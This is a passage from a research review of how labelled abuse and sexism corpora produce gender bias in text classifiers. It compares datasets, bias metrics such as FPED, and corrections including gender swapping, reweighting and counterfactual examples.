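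The entries' errors had more than one cause. About 39% of the predictions for sentences with "nonna" (grandmother) were wrong, which Fersini and colleagues attribute to the word being an unusual target. That supports Dixon and colleagues' argument that a classifier needs enough examples of a word, at least for rare words. Most entries also wrongly classified crude insults to men as misogyny when the tweet gave only the man's account name, as in one aimed at a male footballer. They had apparently learned to treat crudeness as a sign of misogyny.

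In *Is My Model Biased?*, Godoy and Tommasel compared the 2018 AMI tweets with two other misogyny corpora. TRAC-2 contains posts from social media and video-sharing sites, and the third corpus contains definitions from Urban Dictionary, a website where users explain slang. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on each corpus and recorded the probability of misogyny that each classifier assigned to single words.

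| Corpus | Training texts | Misogynous | Harmless held-out texts flagged | Ordinary words for women among the five highest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI 2018 | 4,000 | 45% | 33% | "female" (0.92), "lady" (0.91) |
| TRAC-2 | 4,263 | 7% | 4% | none |
| Urban Dictionary | 1,599 | 45% | 8% | "female" (1.00), "woman" (1.00) |

The AMI and Urban Dictionary classifiers showed gender bias even though their classes were nearly equal in size. The low share of misogyny in TRAC-2 may have reduced bias there, because it lowers the score of any word that is weak evidence by itself. But the corpora also differ in source and language (several of TRAC-2's highest-scoring words are Hindi slurs), so class balance may not be the cause.

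The Urban Dictionary corpus also shows bias that testing on held-out texts can miss. The classifier trained on it labelled the word "woman" on its own as misogynous with complete confidence, yet it flagged only 8% of the harmless definitions in the test set. Godoy and Tommasel do not report a score for "man", so this is evidence of a false association with women but not of a gap between the genders.

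### Mixed sampling and selection by recipient

The corpus for a 2023 competition on online sexism shows how sampling can weaken the link between female words and the sexist label. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, took 10,000 posts each from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They used six methods on each site:

- 1,000 posts with a sexist keyword
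- 1,000 posts with a sexist keyword and a topic word such as "she" or "girl"
- 1,000 posts spread evenly over Perspective's toxicity scores
- 1,000 posts spread evenly over the scores of their own sexism classifier
- 1,000 posts on which the two classifiers strongly disagreed
- 5,000 posts chosen by combining topic words with other Perspective scores

Nineteen trained annotators, all women, labelled the posts, with three judgments per post. Experts settled every disagreement about whether a post was sexist. Of the 20,000 posts, 4,854 (24%) were labelled sexist.

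At least 12,000 posts contain a topic word, so at most 40% of those posts could be sexist, even if every sexist post contained one. If the topic words all refer to women, they are together at most 2.1 times as frequent in sexist posts as in harmless ones, though an individual word could be more skewed towards sexist posts.

Kirk and colleagues counted only abuse of women as sexism, and the annotators marked 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist posts as abuse aimed mainly at another group. A classifier has to identify the target to separate those posts from the sexist ones, so this definition makes some sensitivity to female words necessary, however the posts are collected. The competition ranked entries by F1, which does not show whether they were too sensitive to those words.

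Amnesty International and the company Element AI chose tweets by whom they mentioned rather than by topic. For *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians*, Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues started from 14.5 million tweets that mentioned at least one of 778 women in politics or journalism during 2017. They selected 215,000 at random and added 60,000 that an existing classifier had picked out. They recorded how much this addition raised each tweet's chance of selection, so that researchers can weight the tweets to recover the natural proportions.

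Volunteers labelled 157,000 of the tweets. Even with the boosting, only about 10% of their labels were "problematic" or "abusive", and they gave the type as "sexism or misogyny" in only about a fifth of those cases. Collecting tweets sent to women can therefore yield many harmless tweets and many kinds of abuse, whereas searching for sexism yields mostly one kind of abuse.

Agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.26 among volunteers and 0.54 among three experts. The study includes no test of gender words. Because every recipient is a woman, the corpus alone cannot show how the same classifier performs on tweets to men. A matching sample of tweets to male politicians and journalists would allow that comparison.

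### Comparisons that hold something constant

Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, compared five English and six Arabic corpora on class balance, posting dates, authors, topics, characteristic words, agreement between labellers and performance on other corpora. Only one of the eleven included individual labellers' judgments, so the researchers could rarely check for bias among labellers.

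Their lists of characteristic words fill a gap in Park and colleagues' explanation. In Waseem and Hovy's corpus, the top ten words for sexism include "women", "girls", "female", "men" and "woman". In Founta and colleagues' corpus, neither the "abusive" nor the "hateful" list contains an ordinary gender word, and both consist mostly of swear words, slurs and common verbs. One would expect this difference if a skewed distribution of gender words caused the bias. Wiegand and colleagues' ranking, which favoured rarer words, did not show it.

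Wich and colleagues also trained BERT on equally large samples from the five English corpora and tested each version on all five. The version trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets did worse across the corpora than those trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets and on two other general corpora. Sample size cannot explain this difference, but the comparison did not measure F1 separately for women and men, so it doesn't rule out an effect of size on gender bias.

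To separate topic from label, *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* used a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The study sorted tweets from both of Park and colleagues' source corpora into 20 topics and then into three groups. This is the share of tweets that the classifier flagged:

| Tweets | General topics | Identity groups and insults | Topics typical of Wikipedia |
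|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta and colleagues) | 94% | 96% | 91% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 29% | 26% | 17% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 37% | 36% | 20% |

Within each group of topics, the classifier's results for abusive and sexist tweets differ by at least 65 percentage points. Among tweets with the same label, results differ by no more than 17 points between topic groups. The label therefore seems to matter much more than the topic, although the topic groups are broad and could hide differences between narrower subjects, such as cooking and football. The sexist tweets are also less explicit, and the classifier flagged all the sexist tweets in the topic made up of swear words.

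A controlled comparison would therefore need the same positive label in both corpora. Röttger and colleagues come close to such a comparison. They trained BERT to detect hateful tweets, using Founta and colleagues' corpus and an older corpus of 24,783 tweets collected by searching for words from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hateful terms. Crowd workers labelled both corpora, and only 5 to 6% of the tweets in each are hateful.

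The version trained on the Hatebase corpus flagged 79% of neutral sentences such as "We are a group of women", each ending with one of seven groups. The version trained on Founta and colleagues' corpus flagged 41%. For positive statements such as "I love [group]", the Hatebase version flagged 78% and the other 47%. Class balance cannot explain these differences, but size or collection method could, because the Hatebase corpus is a quarter as large and comes entirely from a keyword search. The results combine women with six other groups and do not include men.

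Davidson and colleagues' study of racial bias is a good model for a proper test of gender bias because only the training corpus varied. They avoided pretrained word vectors so that any bias would come from the corpora. Two of the corpora came from the same keyword search but had different labellers, which keeps the collection method constant. Researchers could repeat this design with pairs of sentences about women and men instead of the two groups of tweets. This would show whether Founta and colleagues' corpus is unusually good or Waseem and Hovy's is unusually bad.

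### Gender words in newer models

The 2018 classifiers learned to detect abuse mostly from one labelled corpus. Newer classifiers start from a language model pretrained on much of the web, so the labelled corpus could matter less.

Jin and colleagues inserted each of seven groups into 333 sentence patterns and measured how far each group's score lay from the pattern's median. All five classifiers gave low scores for women and disabled people and high scores for gay people, Black people and Muslims, even though most of the classifiers had learned from different labelled data. This similarity suggests a common cause, perhaps in the web text or in how people generally label such statements.

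The size of the error varied a good deal between models. ToxDect, which was trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets, had the largest bias overall, and the larger Llama Guard had more even results across groups than the smaller one. Both the labelled corpus and the model therefore seem to affect bias.

The stronger systems rarely raised false alarms about women. Of the GPT-written texts about women that Perspective and the Llama Guard models flagged, 98 to 100% were hateful. Their main error was missing hateful texts. When Jin and colleagues corrected Perspective's scores for the average shift they had measured for women, the share of hateful texts about women that it caught rose from 62% to 78%, while precision fell only from 98% to 95%. The word naming the group therefore caused many of the misses.

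Fine-tuning can still change a large model considerably. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) merged ten labelled corpora, including the "call me sexist, but" tweets, and used them to fine-tune Microsoft's Phi-4 language model. The fine-tuned model reached an average F1 of 0.89 on the merged data, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.74 for Llama Guard. The comparison favours the fine-tuned model because it had been trained on these corpora's labelling standards.

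On GPT-HateCheck, a set of machine-written test texts, the ready-made moderators instead outperformed the researchers' model until the researchers also fine-tuned it on a tenth of that set. It then performed about as well as the moderators. A modest number of labelled examples can therefore teach a model a particular standard, and probably that standard's gender skew too.

Some moderation models still miss subtle sexism. In one example from Machlovi and colleagues, OpenAI's model flagged a tweet expressing surprise at seeing a woman park well, but Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma did not. Llama Guard also passed a tweet about distrusting female football commentators, a kind of remark common in Waseem and Hovy's corpus. The study has no paired test of women and men.

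The direction of the bias now depends on the training labels and the type of error. Sobhani and Delany's BERT classifier, trained on sexism and racism labels, was still biased against women, while Surana's, trained on general toxicity labels, was slightly biased in the opposite direction. The old error of flagging praise of women is therefore not universal. Wang and Song's tests of language models did not include men, so these results do not establish whether women or men fare worse when large language models are used as moderators.

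### Corpora and measured gender bias

An empty cell in the last column means the studies discussed here did not measure a gap between women and men. Other empty cells mark details those studies do not give. Sizes are for the version or training portion the researchers used.

| Corpus | Texts | Abusive share | Collection | Labellers | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist-tweet corpus | 18,000 | 24–33% | 17 search terms | researchers and activists | FPED 0.136–0.365, against women |
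| Abusive-tweet corpus | 60,000 | 14–18.5% | boosted random | crowd workers | FPED 0.001–0.045 |
| Civil Comments (Surana's sample) | 160,000 | about 8% | news-site comments | crowd workers | BPSN AUC 0.880 for women, 0.865 for men |
| "Call me sexist, but" tweets | 1,280 | 60% | search for one phrase | crowd workers who passed a test | |
| AMI 2018, English | 4,000 | 45% | | crowd workers | |
| AMI 2020, Italian | 5,000 | 47% | | | |
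| TRAC-2 | 4,263 | 7% | social media and video sites | | |
| Urban Dictionary | 1,599 | 45% | user-written definitions | | |
| SemEval-2023 | 20,000 | 24% | six methods, Reddit and Gab | 19 trained women, with experts | |
| Amnesty and Element AI | 157,000 | about 10% of labels | tweets mentioning 778 women, boosted random | volunteers | |
| Hatebase tweets | 24,783 | 83% (6% hateful) | search for words from a dictionary of hate | crowd workers | |

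## Corrections to the data and what they show about the cause

Corpora differ in many ways at once, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the cause of gender bias. A correction can serve as an experiment because it is meant to change one property of a single corpus and leave the rest as it was. If the correction removes the gender gap, that property was probably part of the cause. This inference fails if the correction also changes something else that matters, or if it only cancels a bias from another source.

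### Three corrections to the sexist-tweet corpus

Park and colleagues tried three corrections on networks that used word2vec vectors:

- Gender swapping adds copies of tweets with the male and female words exchanged and the label unchanged.
- Debiased embeddings replace the word2vec vectors with a published version from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes.
- Pre-training teaches the network on the abusive-tweet corpus first. The researchers then attach a new final layer and train the network on the sexist tweets at a slower rate.

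| Correction | CNN, FPED | GRU, FPED | α-GRU, FPED | CNN, template AUC | GRU, template AUC | α-GRU, template AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.306 | 0.635 | 0.633 | 0.631 |
| debiased embeddings | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.330 | 0.627 | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| swapping | 0.104 | 0.040 | 0.098 | 0.676 | 0.657 | 0.667 |
| swapping, debiased embeddings | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
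| pre-training | 0.240 | 0.181 | 0.212 | 0.650 | 0.761 | 0.756 |
| swapping, pre-training | 0.122 | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.671 | 0.768 | 0.814 |
| all three | 0.095 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.703 | 0.854 | 0.912 |

Park and colleagues found that gender swapping alone cut the false positive equality difference (FPED) by 60 to 84%, while pre-training alone cut it by 9 to 31%. Debiased embeddings alone increased FPED in all three networks. Compared with swapping alone, adding pre-training to swapping raised FPED in the CNN and the GRU and lowered it only in the α-GRU.

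Combining gender swapping with debiased embeddings gave the best result for the GRU and also cut its FNED from 0.301 to 0.006. Its AUC on held-out tweets fell from 0.887 to 0.873. Any correction that works should lower held-out AUC somewhat, because the held-out tweets have the same skew as the training data.

### What swapping does to the word counts

In the word-count example, if "man" appears in 5% of each class and no tweet contains both words, swapping has this effect:

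| | Abusive tweets (with the word) | Harmless tweets (with the word) | Abusive share of the word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "woman", before | 1,000 (100) | 2,000 (40) | 71% | 5 |
| "man", before | 1,000 (50) | 2,000 (100) | 33% | 1 |
| either word, after | 1,150 (150) | 2,140 (140) | 52% | 2 |

Gender swapping closes the gap between the words for women and men, but it splits the skew between them instead of removing it, so "man" also becomes evidence of abuse. The false positive equality difference (FPED) cannot detect this because it only compares women with men.

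Gender swapping is also an imperfect test of what causes the bias. It enlarges the corpus, and it trains the network to treat the genders alike, which would counteract bias from the word vectors as well as bias from the labels.

### The same tweets with different weights

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* avoids both problems by changing how much each tweet counts during training. The weight of a tweet with label *y* and gender words *z* is

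$$w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid z)}$$

Each tweet's weight is its label's share of the whole corpus divided by that label's share among tweets with the same gender words. In the example, an abusive tweet with "woman" gets a weight of 0.47 and a harmless one gets 2.33. After weighting, the abusive share of tweets with "woman" drops to 33%, the same as in the whole corpus, so the word's ratio becomes 1. Weighting adds no tweets and leaves the class balance unchanged.

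For comparison, the study tried swapping, which added 2,723 tweets, roughly a quarter of the training data, to its smaller copy of the sexist-tweet corpus.

| Correction | Held-out AUC | Template AUC | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.204 | 0.147 |
| swapping | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| weighting | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.086 | 0.057 |
| debiased embeddings | 0.900 | 0.624 | 0.099 | 0.049 |
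| debiased embeddings, swapping | 0.890 | 0.611 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| debiased embeddings, weighting | 0.881 | 0.647 | 0.024 | 0.007 |

Weighting cut FPED by 61% and swapping cut it by 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra tweets that swapping adds therefore explain little of its effect. The weighting result is the best evidence that the link between gender words and labels caused much of the bias, because weighting did not change the size, class balance, topics, authors or labels.

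Weighting assumes that in an unbiased corpus, a tweet's gender words would not help predict its label. That is reasonable for general abuse but doubtful for sexism, which is about gender by definition. Weighting may therefore remove some useful information along with the skew, and it reduced held-out AUC more than swapping did.

The same study also trained a network on most of a set of 1.8 million news comments, a hundred times as many texts as in the sexist-tweet corpus. Bias remained even with this much data, with an FPED of 3.09 summed over 50 identity groups. Weighting reduced it to 0.09, partly because the overall false positive rate on the templates dropped from 3.5% to 0.1%, leaving few false positives that could be spread unevenly across groups.

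### Debiased embeddings

Debiased embeddings raised FPED in Park and colleagues' networks but cut it by two-thirds in the second study. The uncorrected vectors were word2vec in the first study and GloVe in the second. If the second study used the published debiased word2vec vectors, its debiased and uncorrected vectors differed in more than gender stereotypes.

Debiased embeddings alone will probably do little to reduce gender bias. The correction removes stereotypes from words such as job titles but still gives "woman" and "man" different vectors, so a network can learn from skewed labels that one of them indicates sexism. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, add that such methods leave each word with much the same neighbours as before.

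They tested the connection directly by making word vectors more or less stereotyped, using two other methods that do move words to new neighbours. They then trained a CNN on the abusive-tweet corpus with each version of the vectors and compared its results on tweets aimed at women and at men. The stereotypes in the vectors had no consistent relation to the classifier's gender gap.

In that experiment, the CNN with unmodified vectors was also tested on 10,000 real tweets that the team had labelled by target. It found 6 percentage points less of the hate speech aimed at men than of that aimed at women. Its precision was 10 points higher for men with FastText vectors and 4 points lower with word2vec. The abusive-tweet corpus, which gave near-zero gaps on Park and colleagues' templates, can therefore produce a classifier with noticeable gaps on real tweets, though differences in content between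 tweets aimed at women and those aimed at men may explain part of these gaps.

### Why pre-training raised the AUC more than it closed the gap

Pre-training raised the GRU's template AUC from 0.633 to 0.761 but cut its FPED only from 0.254 to 0.181. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the score of each template sentence varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, that an offensive word raises it by *a*, and that a female word raises it by *g*. With the equal-error-rate threshold set on the templates, the gap between the false positive rates is

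$$\mathrm{FPED}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g-a}{2}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g+a}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Values of *a* and *g* chosen to resemble the GRU give:

| Effect of an offensive word (*a*) | Effect of a female word (*g*) | Template AUC | FPED | Measured for the GRU (AUC, FPED) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.27 | no correction: 0.633, 0.254 |
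| 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.24 | pre-training: 0.761, 0.181 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | swapping: 0.657, 0.040 |

A network that has learned more about offensive words ranks the sentences much better, even if a female word still raises the score as much as before. Pre-training on the abusive-tweet corpus should have this effect, because the corpus contains many crude insults to all kinds of targets. The network was trained on the sexist tweets last, so it could have relearned the link between female words and the positive label. The measured FPED of 0.181 is below the model's 0.24, so pre-training probably weakened the effect of female words somewhat.

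The CNN does not fit this account, because pre-training hardly changed its template AUC. Training on the sexist tweets may have overwritten more of what the CNN learned in pre-training, but Park and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

Pre-training is only a weak test of the effect of dataset size. It raised the number of tweets the network was trained on from 18,000 to 78,000, but the additional 60,000 were labelled for something other than sexism and were used only in pre-training. Adding 60,000 tweets labelled for sexism might have had a larger effect, or no effect if they had been collected with the same search as the original 18,000.

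### Corrections to larger models

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared swapping with class balancing in three models: BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. They used news comments labelled by the group they mention. To balance the classes, they generated extra toxic comments by substituting words in existing ones until about half the comments about every group were toxic.

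Swapping reduced the gap in false positive rates between women and men to between 0.001 and 0.003 and slightly improved AUC in all three models. Correcting the class balance left a gap of 0.005 to 0.007 and lowered AUC. Both corrections also reduced the gap in the share of toxic comments found.

Elsafoury and colleagues also swapped the genders in test comments and measured the average change in score. The change was at most 0.001 in the original models and slightly smaller in models trained on gender-swapped data, but 0.025 to 0.042 in models trained on data corrected for class balance. The corrected data had almost the same toxic share for comments about women and men, so equal shares are not always enough to prevent bias. One likely reason is that the generated comments mention women and men in different contexts, whereas swapping places both in the same contexts. The comparison also favours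 swapping somewhat, because the same tool produced the swapped training and test comments.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reweighting. They studied other language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where no single word should determine the answer. They weighted the training examples to even out the labels for thousands of words at once. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased but still clearly depended on those words, even without pretraining.

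The weights had also strengthened the links between the labels and pairs of neighbouring words. In the tweet example, if most of the 40 harmless tweets with "woman" contain "good woman", giving them more weight makes that phrase strong evidence that a tweet is harmless, but "woman" in any other phrase may still count as abuse. Weighting for a short list of gender words seems to work better than weighting for a whole vocabulary, but a developer should test it on phrases that are rare in the corpus.

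Filtering takes the opposite approach and discards tweets. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) reduced the abusive-tweet corpus to a third of its size in several ways and trained RoBERTa on what remained. One filter removes tweets that simple classifiers can label easily. Another tracks the network's predictions for each tweet during training and keeps the tweets whose predictions are wrong or keep changing. A random third of the corpus served as the control for size.

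The tweets that were hard or ambiguous for the network had the weakest links between labels and either swear words or identity terms. Classifiers trained on these tweets were still biased towards such words and towards African American English. Relabelling tweets reduced dialect bias more, which suggests that part of the problem was in the labels themselves and could not be corrected by selecting among the existing tweets.

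Later work has applied swapping to the text used to train language models before they are trained on labelled tweets. *Rewriting History* (2025) changed only the pronouns in training documents about stereotyped professions, and language models of two sizes then distinguished less between sentences that fit the stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) continued BERT's pretraining on swapped text, which cut a measure of its preference between "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08. However, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' results show that less stereotyped word representations need not produce a fairer abuse classifier.

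Swapped copies can also lower accuracy, because they nearly duplicate the originals. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), swapping cut the accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points but reduced overall accuracy. Varied examples written by a language model left a gap of 1.9 points but did not reduce overall accuracy.

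Park and Cho changed the model instead of the data. They trained a second network to predict a tweet's gender words from the classifier's internal vector, and adjusted the vector until the predictions failed. On Waseem and Hovy's original tweets, this reduced the FPED from 1.57 to 0.45 percentage points, while the AUC fell only from 90.8 to 90.5. Such a method can be useful, but it provides little evidence about the cause of the bias, since it would suppress gender information wherever the bias came from.

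### Counterfactual examples

A gender-swapped tweet keeps its label. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) uses "counterfactual example" to mean a tweet edited as little as possible to reverse its label, for example from sexist to harmless. The aim is to teach a classifier exactly what makes a text sexist.

Sen and colleagues replaced half of the harmless training texts with counterfactuals that crowd workers had made from sexist ones. They tested the classifiers on 2,224 tweets with gender words, 1,046 of them harmless:

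| Classifier | Training texts | Average F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| BERT | with counterfactuals | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| logistic regression | original | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| logistic regression | with counterfactuals | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The classifiers found more sexism but also flagged many more harmless tweets. This may be because an easy way to make a sexist tweet harmless is to replace "woman" with a neutral word. In the word-count model's example, if half of the 2,000 harmless tweets are edits of this kind, only 20 of the 2,000 still contain "woman", and the word's ratio doubles from 5 to 10.

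This experiment reversed the earlier one. The link between gender words and labels was stronger, and there were more false alarms. The cause is harder to isolate here because the share of sexist texts also rose, from 44% to 50%, and the classifiers flagged more tweets of every kind. The test set also included no comparison between women and men.

The effect of the edits depends on their type. For hate speech, more than half of the edits changed emotional words instead of identity terms. BERT's false positive rate on the HateCheck test sentences then fell from 0.24 to 0.08, partly because the model stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues recommend mixing several kinds of edits.

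### Checks before training

A corpus builder can look for the same faults before training a model. The simplest check is to calculate what share of the tweets containing each gender word are abusive, then compare it with the share for the whole corpus and for the matching word of the other gender. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, for example, 57.4% of those containing "gay" were toxic, but only 13.1% of those containing "black" were. When *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* weighted these comments to even out the shares, FPED fell from 7.41 to 4.80.

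Elsafoury and colleagues recommend comparing both the number of texts about each group and the share of those texts that are toxic. In ALBERT and RoBERTa, larger differences in either measure went with larger gaps between groups in the classifier's results. The pattern was not consistent in BERT, and each correlation is based on only three attributes (gender, race and religion).

Words unrelated to gender can also mislead a classifier, so the next check is to list the words most closely tied to each label. Wiegand and colleagues propose this when no second corpus is available for testing, and they found the football words this way. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), "is", "trash" and the full stop ranked highly on such a list for the Hatebase tweets. "Is" and "trash" were also among the words that most influenced a classifier on tweets it got wrong.

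The choice of statistic affects the list. Because PMI favours rare words, *Competency Problems* (2021) proposes a significance test that also takes the number of occurrences into account. For a word that appears in *n* tweets, with abusive share *s* and class balance *b*, a standard test of this kind is

$$z=\frac{s-b}{\sqrt{b(1-b)/n}}$$

In the example, "woman" has a PMI of 1.1 and a *z* of 9.6. A word that occurs in three tweets, all abusive, has a higher PMI of 1.6 but a *z* of only 2.4, which many words in a large vocabulary would reach by chance. Serrano and colleagues' results are a reason to run the test on pairs of words too.

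A cap on tweets per author prevents a few accounts from dominating a label. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, kept at most 250 tweets per user and class from Waseem and Hovy's corpus and added hateful tweets from the Hatebase corpus. They trained two earlier systems on the combined data and tested them on a different corpus, which was about women and immigrants. F1 for hateful tweets rose from 21% to 53% in one system and from 22% to 62% in the other, although the new training set was half as large.

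These gains look better than they are. A program that flagged every test tweet would have an F1 of 59%. The retrained systems wrongly flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets, up from 4% and 7%. Average F1 over both classes, which takes such errors into account, rose by only 4 and 7 points. The added tweets and the higher share of hateful ones may explain some of that rise.

Another of their tests gives stronger evidence for a cap. When each author's tweets were kept entirely in either the training or the test set, the systems' F1 scores for hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's corpus were only 24% and 7%, so much of their earlier success must have depended on having seen the same authors in training. The right limit depends on the size of the corpus. With a limit of 250 tweets per account, three accounts could still supply half of the 1,490 hateful tweets that remained.

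The last check is also a repair. The builder collects random tweets that contain the search terms or other skewed words, labels them, and adds them to the corpus. If *a* of the *n* tweets containing a word are abusive, and a share *r* of random tweets with that word is abusive, the number needed to bring the word's abusive share down to the class balance is

$$k=\frac{a-bn}{b-r}$$

For "woman" in the example, with *r* at 5%, this comes to 188 tweets. The formula leaves out the small change in class balance caused by the additions, and it works only if random tweets containing the word are abusive less often than tweets in the corpus as a whole.

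Adding a small amount of text can greatly reduce some kinds of bias. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* balanced the identity terms in the 1.8 million news comments by adding 15,249 comments from Wikipedia, about 1% of the training data. FPED fell from 3.09 to 0.18, though FNED hardly changed. As in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the builder has to choose the added comments for the words they contain.
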